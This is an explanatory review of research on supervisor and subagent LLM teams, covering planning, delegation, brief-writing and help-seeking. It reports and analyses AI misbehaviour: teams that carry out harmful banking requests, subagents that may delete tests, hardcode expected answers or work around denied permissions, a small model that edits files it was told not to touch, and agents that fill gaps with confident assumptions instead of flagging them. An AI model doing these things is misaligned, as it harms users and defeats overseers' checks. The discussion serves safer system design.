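Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, studied agents that operate websites from screenshots. Their system has a planner, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager that looks up notes from earlier successful runs. They enlarged one role at a time while holding the others fixed, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on shopping, map and recipe sites. They then fitted the line

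$$y = \alpha \log(x) + \beta$$

where $y$ is the success rate, $x$ is the model's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and $\alpha$ measures how fast success rises with size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave 15.6.

Wu and colleagues call planning the main bottleneck. The slopes are consistent with that, but the actor's slope is close to the planner's, and the fits are rough. Model size accounts for only 58 percent of the variation when the models in all three roles are scaled together, and the researchers had to guess the size of at least one proprietary model.

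Their training experiment is more persuasive. They rewarded one role for successful runs and left the rest of the system unchanged. Training the planner brought success on Amazon tasks to 68.3 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for training the actor. Planner training also did better on the recipe site and on the online course site Coursera, while the two tied on Google Maps. Training both roles together did better on Coursera but much worse on recipes, possibly because the roles had to share one set of parameters. The model that gave the training rewards also graded these tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases. Its grades exactly matched those of human graders on 88 of 100 sampled runs.

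### Why the studies disagree

The word "planner" covers different jobs. AgentCARD's planner writes its plan before the task begins and takes no further part, so the executor has to handle anything unexpected alone. The planner in Wu and colleagues' system checks the screen after each action, revises the plan and names the next step. It makes more of the decisions, which is probably why its ability matters more. PEAR's planner falls between these two. It can inspect the accounts or calendars before planning and can plan again after the executor reports.

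In a version of the PEAR experiment that allowed more rounds of work, Dong and colleagues removed the agents' memory of earlier steps. The score for the team of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fell from 81.6 to 65.6 percent, and restoring only the planner's memory brought it back to 81.0. This gain of about 15 points is nearly as large as the gain from upgrading the planner from nano to mini in the main experiment. Keeping a supervisor informed may therefore help about as much as giving it a better model.

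The tasks also differ. Office errands and shopping sites have conditions that an agent can easily forget, such as a price limit or a minimum rating, and a good planner keeps track of them. Neither study includes anything like AgentCARD's financial documents, where the executor has to find a few figures in a very long text.

The choice of models also matters in ways that a ranking by strength does not capture. GPT-5.4's plans suit MiniMax but seem to confuse GLM, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. Until somebody does, the safest approach is to test the intended pair on a sample of the intended work. Jiang and colleagues tried this by picking the best team on half the tasks in each domain and checking it on the other half. The team they picked was also the best overall in four domains and the second best in finance.

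### A small model in charge of larger ones

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reversed the usual arrangement by training a model with 8 billion parameters to direct a group that included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, several mid-sized general models, and specialists in maths and code. On each of up to 50 turns, the small model reasons about the problem, calls one of these models or an ordinary tool such as web search, and reads the reply.

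Su and colleagues first tested untrained models as supervisors and found that the models delegated in biased ways. GPT-5 sent most of its work to GPT-5-mini, its smaller relative. Qwen3-8B, the small model the researchers later trained, relied heavily on GPT-5. The researchers see two separate faults in this behaviour, favouring related models and choosing the strongest tool available regardless of cost.

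The training was meant to correct this. The small model attempted each practice task several times. Failed attempts received no reward, while the reward for successful ones depended on how much money and time they used and how well they followed the user's preferences about tools. Training then made the choices in above-average attempts more likely. The researchers also varied which tools were available and what they cost, so that the model could not simply memorise a favourite tool.

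They compared the trained model, Orchestrator-8B, with other supervisors on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic subjects), FRAMES (factual questions that require research) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require calling software functions correctly):

| Supervisor | What it could call on | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost, first two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
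| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and other models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |

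GPT-5 did much worse as a supervisor than it did working alone, because it passed its work to a weaker model. Products that put their best model above cheaper ones risk the same problem if the supervisor delegates too readily. The untrained Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 as a supervisor on all three tests, probably helped by its bias toward handing the work to GPT-5.

Most of the small model's improvement therefore came from access to stronger models, which raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.7 to 30.6. Training added another 6.5 points, but its most impressive effect was to cut the cost by two thirds while scores rose. On τ²-Bench, the trained model called GPT-5 in only about 40 percent of its steps.

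Orchestrator-8B leads GPT-5 working alone by only two or three points on each test. That lead might disappear on τ²-Bench, where OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5 but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7. When they replaced the models in the group with ones not used in its training, Orchestrator-8B still beat the other supervisors, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0. A small supervisor can apparently learn which model to call, but it still depends on at least one model in the group being able to answer.

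Delegating to a stronger model is also more forgiving than the usual delegation to weaker ones, because a strong model can often make sense of a vague or clumsy request. A supervisor can't count on weaker subagents to do that.

### A minimum ability for delegating

The software company Writer has some evidence that models below a certain strength delegate badly. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 22 business tasks, first with Writer's old agent software and then with its new version. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it can delegate. Only the new version allowed a model to start subagents.

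The new software cut the average cost of a task by 41 percent and left average quality about the same, at 0.81 compared with 0.78. Quality rose for the stronger models but fell for some weaker ones. Ali and colleagues compared eight abilities on each of the six models. Of the 48 results, 30 improved, 11 stayed level and 7 got worse. All seven losses were on the three smaller models, mainly in tasks that need a lot of coordination, such as multi-step workflows. Only the two strongest models delegated to subagents reliably enough to be usable, scoring 0.85 to 0.86.

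Writer was testing its own product on 22 tasks it chose, so the savings need independent confirmation. The company had less reason to invent the finding about delegation, because it makes a new feature look unsuitable for most of the models tested. Six models are still too few to say where the minimum lies. The study also didn't vary the supervisor's model separately from the subagents', so it can't show whether a weak model failed at giving out the work, doing it, or both.

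Su and colleagues' results with a small supervisor suggest that any such minimum depends on training. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the models companies normally put in charge, but training it with the right rewards was enough for it to delegate competently on three tests. A general-purpose model without that training may need to be much stronger to do the same job.

### Task success and safe supervision

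All of these experiments score teams mainly on whether they finish the task, which a team can do even under a reckless supervisor. In one of PEAR's banking tasks, the user asks the team to pay a bill of 98.70. The grading program checks for a payment of that amount to the right account, so a team that also sent money somewhere else would pass.

PEAR found that teams that were better at ordinary tasks also tended to carry out more harmful requests, so a more capable team may not be a more careful one. Dong and colleagues gave some teams openly harmful requests, such as locking a bank customer out of an account. With Gemini 2.5 Pro planning for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team completed 69 percent of the ordinary tasks and 93 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 64 and 84 percent when Flash filled both roles. They suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better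 at following harmful ones. The trend is tentative because they compared only three pairs in each of two model families.

Su and colleagues measured whether supervisors respected a user's preferences about tools, such as searching local files to protect privacy. Orchestrator-8B followed these preferences better than any of the larger models they tried, including GPT-5. It had been rewarded for this in training, which suggests that developers can teach a supervisor to observe limits by including them in the reward. However, a preference is much less strict than a prohibition, and none of the models in the group was trying to get around it.

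The experiments also give the planner no chance to represent a subagent. PEAR instructs its planner not to ask the user questions. AgentCARD forbids its planner to ask for files or credentials, and if the plan omits a value it should have supplied, AgentCARD instructs the executor to work it out from the tools: "Do not stop and ask." These rules keep the tests automatic and the scores comparable. But a subagent that ran into a locked configuration file, as in the payment example, would have to find a way around it or fail, and a supervisor that would have passed the request on to the user would get no credit.

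## How a stronger agent writes instructions for a weaker one

GPT-5.4's plans helped MiniMax and seemed to confuse GLM, so a plan that suits one executor can be bad for another. A supervisor can do little to prevent this except choose its words well. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, contrasts worded instructions with a typed contract, which would reject a request with a missing value. If the supervisor's instructions leave something out, the subagent usually has to guess.

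### Choosing what to hand down

The supervisor first has to decide whether to delegate. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision on 166 workplace tasks. It classed 89 as suitable for delegation, because parts of the work could run in parallel or because the research would clutter the main agent's context, and 77 as better left to one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 93.5 percent of the tasks better left to one agent. MiniMax-M3 delegated in only 9.0 percent of them, but it also failed to delegate in 79.7 percent of the tasks suitable for delegation.

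The type of subagent available also made a big difference. With general-purpose subagents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 52.8 percent of its opportunities to delegate. Replacing them with specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, cut this to 16.8 percent but raised needless delegation from 9.0 to 57.1 percent.

Even sensible delegation was not always worthwhile. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek their own delegation plan for each task, it solved about as many tasks as it did alone. The tasks it solved took about 13 percent fewer steps but cost more than three times as much. MS-Eval compares main agents and does not vary the gap between them and their subagents, so it can't show what a weaker subagent can handle.

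In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) used much weaker subagents. They put GPT-6.1-Sol in charge of 50 long programming tasks and ran its subagents on MiniCPM5-2B, a model small enough for a laptop. MiniCPM had solved none of the 30 tasks it tried on its own. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of the 50 tasks alone and 22 with the MiniCPM subagents. With the subagents and a short added instruction about delegating, it solved 30.

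GPT-6.1-Sol was instructed to make the code changes itself and delegate only investigation and checking, such as finding the relevant code or running the tests and reporting failures. The instruction also set a 150-word limit on the subagents' reports and included a warning that they could be wrong. Gu and Lin attribute the improvement to the narrow subtasks, which seems plausible. However, the same instruction raised the score from 29 to 34 when the subagents also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the subagents' weakness.

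### The four parts of a delegated agent

Once the supervisor has picked a subtask, it has to set up the agent that will do it. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe any such agent as

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, including what counts as success, $C$ is the context the agent receives, $T$ is its set of tools and $M$ is the model it runs on. For the payment test, $I$ would be to make the test pass without deleting it, and $C$ would include the news that the payment settings had moved. $T$ might be a test runner and a file editor, and $M$ a small, cheap model.

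In the AOrchestra system, the supervisor does none of the work itself. It either creates a subagent by filling in the four parts or ends the job with an answer. The subagent sees only $I$ and $C$ and can use only the tools in $T$. It returns a summary and any files and error messages.

Ruan and colleagues tested the system on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, which call for web searches, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They compared it with three established agent programs, ReAct, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands:

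| Set-up | Gemini 3 Flash does the work | Claude Haiku 4.5 does the work |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.09% | 47.88% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.18% | 40.61% |
| OpenHands | 66.06% | 54.55% |
| AOrchestra, Gemini 3 Flash supervising | 80.00% | 60.61% |
| AOrchestra, Qwen3-8B supervising | 56.97% | not tested |
| AOrchestra, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B supervising | 68.48% | not tested |

Replacing the supervisor with the small model Qwen3-8B lowered the score from 80.00 to 56.97 percent, although Gemini still carried out the tasks. That score beat ReAct but not the other two programs, so a developer with only this supervisor would have gotten better results from OpenHands.

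Fine-tuning Qwen on about 2,000 recorded runs in which Gemini was the supervisor recovered half of the 23-point drop. The trained model also made 56 percent more attempts and nearly doubled the average cost, so the extra attempts may explain part of the recovery. The supervisor also chose the subtasks and decided when to stop, so the original drop wasn't purely due to how it worded instructions.

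In that comparison, the weaker model wrote the instructions. In the Haiku column, the stronger model writes for a weaker one, and the benefit is smaller. Under Gemini's supervision, Haiku scored 6 points more than with the best of the other programs, while Gemini gained 14. On two further tests, of command-line work and software repair, Haiku gained only 1 and 2 points, while Gemini gained 19 and 18. The stronger subagent benefited more from the instructions, possibly because Gemini was writing for a copy of itself.

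### A strong supervisor for a weak programmer

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) found a larger benefit for a weak subagent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervised GPT-5-mini on 200 bug repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. Sonnet couldn't open the code, so it asked the subagent to find out up to three things at a time, read the reports, and wrote a plan that named the cause of the bug, the files to edit, the exact changes, and anything to leave alone. It then reviewed the repair and could send it back.

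GPT-5-mini solved 51 percent of the tasks alone and 62 percent under Sonnet's direction, about as many as Sonnet solved by itself (60 percent). When Sonnet only reviewed finished work and wrote no plan, GPT-5-mini solved 53 percent. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the investigation and the plan.

Extra rounds of work alone can't explain the gain. Liu ran the same procedure on 50 of the tasks with GPT-5-mini as its own supervisor. GPT-5-mini solved 42 percent of them this way, compared with 44 percent working alone and 64 percent under Sonnet. The weak supervisor's plans sounded reasonable but named files that didn't exist or missed the cause of the bug, and the subagent followed them anyway.

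### How a capable writer fails a weaker reader

In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a gap in skill and rank that hinders communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and leave things out of a request, and the junior may be reluctant to question it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect similar problems between AI agents, since models tend to go along with what they are told.

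Gu and Lin printed two briefs that differ in how much they leave unstated. Both were written for a subagent investigating the same programming language project before a change to how it loads modules. GPT-6.1-Sol listed the areas to inspect and asked for the files to change and the relevant test commands. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the project's location, explained what the program is, and asked how one named function finds a file and whether it keeps a cache. A subagent that already knows which details matter could work from either brief, but a weak one would have much less to figure out with Claude's. Claude's briefs averaged 130 words and GPT-6.1-Sol's 45. Gu and Lin didn't test whether the extra length helped, and the two models also differ in what they delegate and when.

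A step can also be too large for the weaker agent. In Liu's work, when GPT-5-mini got a general instruction, such as to investigate how two parts of a program interact, it often described how it would investigate instead of doing it. It was reliable only when it got one specific action at a time. Strong supervisors had trouble finding the right level of detail, and drifted between dictating which lines to read and saying "fix the bug".

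Detailed instructions fail when the agent writing them is wrong. Liu compared three ways of handing over a plan on 50 tasks. Subagents that had to follow the plan exactly solved 52 percent and produced no repair in eight cases, which Liu attributes to plans that didn't match the real code. Subagents that could use their own judgement throughout solved 54 percent but tended to change unrelated things. Subagents that could use their judgement on the first attempt but had to make exact corrections after that did best, solving 64 percent. Liu warns, however, that identical set-ups can differ by 10 points on samples this small, which is about the size of the improvement.

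Giving a subagent too much context is another risk. Ruan and colleagues ran 50 GAIA questions with subagents that received only an instruction, the supervisor's whole history, or a selection from it. They report average scores of 86, 84 and 96 percent, but their figures for each difficulty level work out to 84, 84 and 92. By the latter figures, subagents given the selection answered four more questions correctly than either of the other groups. This is thin evidence, though it fits OpenAI's advice to keep irrelevant detail out of an agent's context. The test didn't compare strong and weak subagents, so it can't show whether irrelevant context hurts weak ones more.

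### Matching the format to the reader

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to write the same plan: a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (a plan laid out like a program) and a prose narrative. The study tested all nine planner-executor pairs of three models. The planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the first page and wrote one plan, which the executor then followed on simulated websites from the WebArena benchmark.

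They chose 158 tasks that five models had failed on all 25 attempts without a separate planner, and ran each pair five times with each format. For every combination they reported the share of tasks solved at least once and how often the runs on those tasks succeeded. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that succeeded. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and narrative plans, for example, it is 5.1 percent times 75 percent, or 3.8 percent. Averaging over the three planners gives:

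| Executor | Subgoals | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini did best with narratives and worst with checklists, while Qwen did best with checklists. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that GPT models are better at using flowing prose because of their training, but didn't test this. The differences are also based on few tasks, since even the most successful pair and format solved only about 17 of the 158 at least once.

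The study doesn't rank its models by strength, so its results don't directly show how to write for weaker agents. They do suggest that a supervisor shouldn't assume its subagent works best with the format the supervisor would prefer. Trying two formats on a few sample tasks would be an easy precaution.

### Dividing work until each piece can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a supervisor should delegate a task only if the result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the supervisor should keep dividing the task until an available check, such as an automated test, can verify each piece. Under this rule, a supervisor would replace "Improve the payment code" with an instruction such as "Make this test pass without changing the test file".

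The written specification should state the subagent's role, the resources it may use, and how often it reports. It should also state how much freedom the subagent has, from carrying out one narrow action to dividing up the work and delegating parts of it. The subagent should have access only to what the subtask needs. The agreement should protect both sides and allow them to renegotiate when circumstances change. Very small jobs should skip this procedure, because writing and checking a contract would take more effort than the work itself.

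*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but does not test it, though others have built or measured things that resemble parts of it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, comes close to putting contract-first decomposition into practice. Its planner writes instructions for executors running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Each executor gets its own subtask and the earlier results it needs, but never sees the overall task. The executor's output goes to verifiers as well as to the next executors.

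Gu and Lin's cost figures support the exception for small jobs. Delegation raised the strong model's cost on 11 percent of the tasks it could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, but on none of the tasks that needed more than 200. Other proposals, further from current products, include open markets where agents bid for subtasks and smart contracts that penalise an agent for breaking an agreement.

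In contract-first decomposition, every piece can pass its check while the whole still fails. For example, a subagent could make the payment test pass by writing the expected answer into the code. Dividing the work further can make this more likely, because a subagent that sees only its own piece may not know what the test is for.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. They want agents to notice when an instruction is ambiguous and question it. A weak subagent may not notice the ambiguity, so the supervisor should tell it in advance when to stop.

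### The payment test, assigned twice

A hurried supervisor might write:

> The payment test is failing. Find out what's wrong with the payment setup and fix it. Let me know when the test passes.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of agents, looks for tasks that are "concrete, bounded, and actionable". This task has no bounds, so the subagent could delete the test or edit live payment settings and still report success. The subagent also doesn't know that the settings have moved, and the last sentence of its instructions lets it finish only by making the test pass.

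The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state the exact question, the files and actions allowed, the form of the report, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. With invented file names, the supervisor could write:

> Fix the failing test `test_card_payment` in `tests/test_payments.py`. The payment settings recently moved from `config/` to `settings/payments/`, so an outdated path is the likely cause, but I haven't confirmed this. Run `pytest tests/test_payments.py` and save the exact error. Find the line in `src/payments/` that causes it, make the smallest change that fixes the cause, and run the tests again. Edit only files in `src/payments/`. Use dummy settings and never contact the live payment service. Do not delete, skip or change any test, and do not write expected answers into the code. You are finished when every test in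 `tests/test_payments.py` passes. Stop and report to me if the system denies you access to something, if the fix needs a change outside `src/payments/`, or if two attempts have failed. Do not try to get around a denied permission. In under 150 words, tell me which file or action you need and why, the exact error, and what you have changed so far.

In the payment example, the subagent would reach the locked configuration file during the second step. Under this brief, it should stop there and report the file's path, the error and why it wanted the file, which is more useful than a message saying only "I need admin access." The supervisor presents the moved folder as a guess, so a subagent that finds a different cause doesn't have to follow a mistaken plan.

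Some of these limits should hold even if the subagent ignores its instructions. MiniCPM edited source files in 9 of Gu and Lin's 50 runs, even though its instructions reserved code changes for the stronger model. A supervisor that can choose the subagent's tools could make the test folder read-only and withhold the live payment credentials. If the subagent is as weak as MiniCPM, the supervisor should probably delegate only the first two steps and make the repair itself.

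## How a weaker agent's request is interpreted and passed upward

The detailed brief for the payment test tells the subagent to stop and report if the system denies it access. To do this, the subagent has to notice that it is stuck and state what it needs. The supervisor then has to work out what the subagent means and check it, for example by reading the error message. It can then answer the question, fix the problem itself, refuse, or escalate to a person.

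A request can go wrong at any of these steps. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in agent workflows, describes a phone agent that learned a login system expected a phone number as the username but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept submitting the wrong credentials without asking for clarification, although a short message from either agent could have prevented the failure.

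### How many workers one expert can serve

Companies had to organise requests for help long before AI agents existed. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) showed that a hierarchy is a natural solution for firms in which it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Ordinary workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the harder or more unusual ones.

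In a simple version of the model, each worker meets one problem per period and solves a share $F$ of them. Each problem that a worker refers upward takes up $h$ of the expert's time, where 1 is everything the expert has in a period. A group of $n$ workers therefore takes up $nh(1-F)$. Setting this equal to 1 gives the largest group that one expert can serve:

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

If each referral takes a fifth of the expert's time, so that $h = 0.2$, the expert can serve 50 workers who solve 90 percent of their problems, but only 12.5 who solve 60 percent:

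$$\frac{1}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 50 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{0.2 \times 0.4} = 12.5$$

An AI supervisor can often run as several copies at once, so money is more likely than time to limit its use. The calculation is otherwise much the same, since a developer who pays for slightly better subagents may save more than the extra cost on calls to the expensive supervisor.

The formula assumes that workers refer every problem they can't solve. Suppose that subagents fail to solve 10 percent of their problems and ask about only 60 percent of those. The supervisor hears about 6 percent of all problems, and the other 4 percent fail silently. If $a$ is the share of unsolved problems that the subagents ask about, then

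$$\text{silent failures} = (1-F)(1-a) = 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$$

Silent failures also make the hierarchy look more efficient than it is to a developer who checks only the supervisor's workload. When workers refer only 6 percent of problems to the expert, the formula gives 83 workers per expert instead of 50.

Needless questions, by contrast, reduce the number of workers the expert can serve. If the subagents asked about every problem they couldn't solve and a fifth of those they could, 28 percent of all problems would reach the expert, who could then serve only about 18 workers. A good subagent therefore has to ask for help when, and only when, it needs it.

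### Whether agents know when to ask

Current agents often don't ask when they should. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) removed a few critical details from otherwise well-defined tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a human. The agents usually filled the gaps with confident assumptions and produced plausible but wrong work, without mentioning any uncertainty.

In Scale Labs' *HIL-BENCH*, leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when given full information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to detect what information was missing. *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by the same team (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), puts the best result with a tool for asking questions at around 30 percent. These scores count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts.

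*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of 1.5 questions per software task and 1.0 per database task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 and 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per database task, which the paper describes as too many.

Claude asked about roughly 49 percent of the missing details, and 40 percent of its questions concerned a real gap. On software tasks alone, these figures fell to 35 and 26 percent. All of these figures are below the 60 percent in the example above.

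The benchmark tests strong models that ask people for help, so it doesn't show how often a weak subagent would ask a stronger supervisor. But if the strongest models of early 2026 missed about half the gaps, there is little reason to expect a small model to notice more. Scale Labs reports that reinforcement learning can correct this weakness in judgement, so the problem may come more from training than from model size.

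Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested models that could consult an expert, for a score penalty, while answering questions. When waiting for the expert lowered the score by 0.8 points, never asking would have maximized the expected score. The seven models in the main test still asked between 20.3 and 96.2 percent of the time.

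All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, but they responded badly to the other factors that should have mattered. Six asked more often when the penalty for waiting was highest than when there was none. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent barely changed how often the models asked, even when consulting carried no penalty.

Differences between the tests make the two results easier to reconcile. The question-answering test gives the model one short question and a clear offer of help, while HiL-Bench requires it to detect a missing detail during a longer job. A supervisor might therefore get too many questions about difficulties that a subagent can easily detect and too few about those it has overlooked.

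### A cheap model with a stronger advisor

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested a weaker agent that could consult a stronger one, which is closer to a subagent's situation. Gemini 3 Flash, set to low reasoning effort, did the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high effort, gave advice but never took over. They varied how the system decided when to consult, using tasks in software repair, command-line work and telecom customer service:

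| What decides when to consult | Software repair | Command-line work | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation, Flash works alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| The system's own coordinating agent | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Chance | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Fixed rules: at the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
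| ARIA, a trained controller | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| No consultation, Pro does everything | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

The coordinating agent rarely consulted Pro, averaging 0.41 requests per software task, 0.61 per command-line task and 0.48 per customer service task. Most of these requests came in the final third of the work. They seem to have been reasonably well chosen, because asking at random times took about six times as many requests per software task without solving more of the tasks.

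ARIA takes the decision away from the agents. It can step in before each new instruction to Flash, when progress stalls, and just before the final answer. At each of these points it considers how far the work has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether Pro has already given advice. This gives only 24 possible situations, and ARIA learns from practice runs whether to consult in each one. It tries to maximise

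$$G = Y - \kappa N$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the team solves the task and 0 if it fails, $N$ is the number of consultations, and $\kappa$ is the price of each one. Flash's own confidence plays no part in the decision.

ARIA learned to consult at different points in different kinds of work. In software repair, 53.5 percent of its consultations came just before the final answer, while in customer service 82.2 percent came late in the work but before that point. In software repair, it consulted about as often as the fixed rules did, but its success rate was 7 points higher. In command-line work, it solved no more tasks than the fixed rules did, possibly because the tasks had less in common. Each test set had only 40 or 50 tasks, and Sowietzki and colleagues tried only one pair of models, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

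Frequent advice can also work on some tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues tested a strategy of consulting at every opportunity, and when they raised its limit from four consultations to ten, the software score rose by 20.7 points. However, this took nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA used, and the same change lowered the customer service score.

The weaker agent still has to use the answer it receives. In 58 percent of ARIA's remaining software failures, the main fault was that Flash received relevant advice and didn't act on it. A model classified the failures, and human reviewers confirmed the pattern on a sample. Sowietzki and colleagues mention another system, SWE-Protégé, that trains a small agent both to recognise when it needs an expert and to follow the expert's guidance. This seems sensible, since asking at better times wouldn't by itself make the agent follow the advice.

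Anthropic has published results for its own version of the arrangement. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. With the same advisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.7 points on software repair in several programming languages. Sonnet's gain is harder to attribute to the advisor, because Anthropic also changed the instructions and turned off Sonnet's extended reasoning for the advised runs.

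Developers can encourage an agent to ask for help by telling it what to look for. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) instructs a model doing research to check after every search whether the passages it has found support each link in its answer. The model should consider asking if a link is missing, passages conflict, repeated searches aren't making progress, or its answer relies on memory. For the payment test, developers might similarly tell the subagent to ask whenever it is about to invent a setting it couldn't read.

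### What the supervisor needs to be told

A weaker agent may ask for help at the right time but describe its problem badly. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes a design that avoids this by always leaving the executor's request empty. The executor only decides when to ask, and the software sends the advisor the full conversation, including every tool result. In the payment example, the advisor could read the "permission denied" error and see that the subagent wanted admin access to open one file. But the advisor has no tools, so it couldn't open the file to check.

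An ordinary supervisor often sees only the subagent's report. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish two reasons the report might not be enough. The message may lack necessary information, either because its form can't carry that information or because the sender leaves it out. Or the receiver may have the information and fail to use it.

Chu and Shen tested these problems with small artificial tasks whose ideal answers they could calculate. The same model filled every role within each test, so the results are not direct evidence about a strong supervisor working with a weak subagent.

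One task shows how the form of a message can lose information. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent can truthfully report only a 50 percent chance that they match. Exchanging those estimates gets the agents nowhere, but exchanging the connector types settles the question. Chu and Shen measure the loss as

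$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

where $R^*(P^*)$ is the lowest average error that anyone could achieve from accurate probability reports, and $R^*(U)$ is the lowest from the underlying facts. Their error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. For the connectors, the loss is $\log 2 - 0$, or about 0.69, so the reports have thrown away everything useful.

In a longer version that also covered capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the facts gave the right answer in all 60. A subagent that reports which payment setting it found may therefore be much more helpful than one that reports "I'm 50 percent sure the payment settings are right."

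#### One message or a question and answer

In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent holds a manual and another knows an error code. The manual lists 16 or 64 codes and whether each requires service. In the one-shot version, the manual holder sends as many entries as fit without knowing which code matters. In the query-and-reply version, the other agent sends the code first, and the manual holder replies with the entry for that code.

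In the main test, with messages limited to 64 tokens, both Qwen models gave 74 correct answers out of 100 with the one-shot method and 100 with the query-and-reply method. When all the agents already knew the code, both methods gave 100 correct answers, so the advantage came from learning what the other agent needed.

A question can greatly reduce the amount of communication needed. Identifying one of 64 entries takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, and the yes-or-no reply takes one more. Without the question, the manual holder has to send enough to answer any possible query, and that amount grows in proportion to the length of the manual.

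A supervisor faces a similar choice when it writes a brief. It can try to include every fact the subagent might need, or let the subagent ask when it finds something missing. Asking isn't always better. When Chu and Shen used a compact code to fit the whole manual into one message, sending that message was as accurate as query and reply for manuals of up to 64 entries. Query and reply also used roughly three times as much computation in the original test, because it needed three model calls instead of one.

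Query and reply fails if the agent doesn't send its question. Gemma, a small Google model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right with query and reply, compared with 37 from a single message. In the 16 cases where both the code and the correct entry arrived, Gemma always answered correctly.

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model occasionally left out the code, but the 27-billion-parameter model never did. When agents took turns, all 18 of the smaller model's errors came in cases where the code was missing. In 17 of them, the agent giving the final answer was completely certain of its guess. This is worrying because a supervisor might be just as certain when it interprets a subagent's vague request. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise warns that agents may make up the details that an ambiguous message leaves out.

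Short message limits can also lead agents to leave out important facts. In one version of the connector task, agents took turns within the 64-token limit, and the first agent's instructions advised it to send no more than two facts. It had three relevant facts, which would just have fitted within the token limit. The smaller Qwen model left out the temperature requirement in 46 of 60 cases, and the larger one did so in 40. The payment brief's 150-word limit is much looser, but a supervisor should still list the facts that the report must contain.

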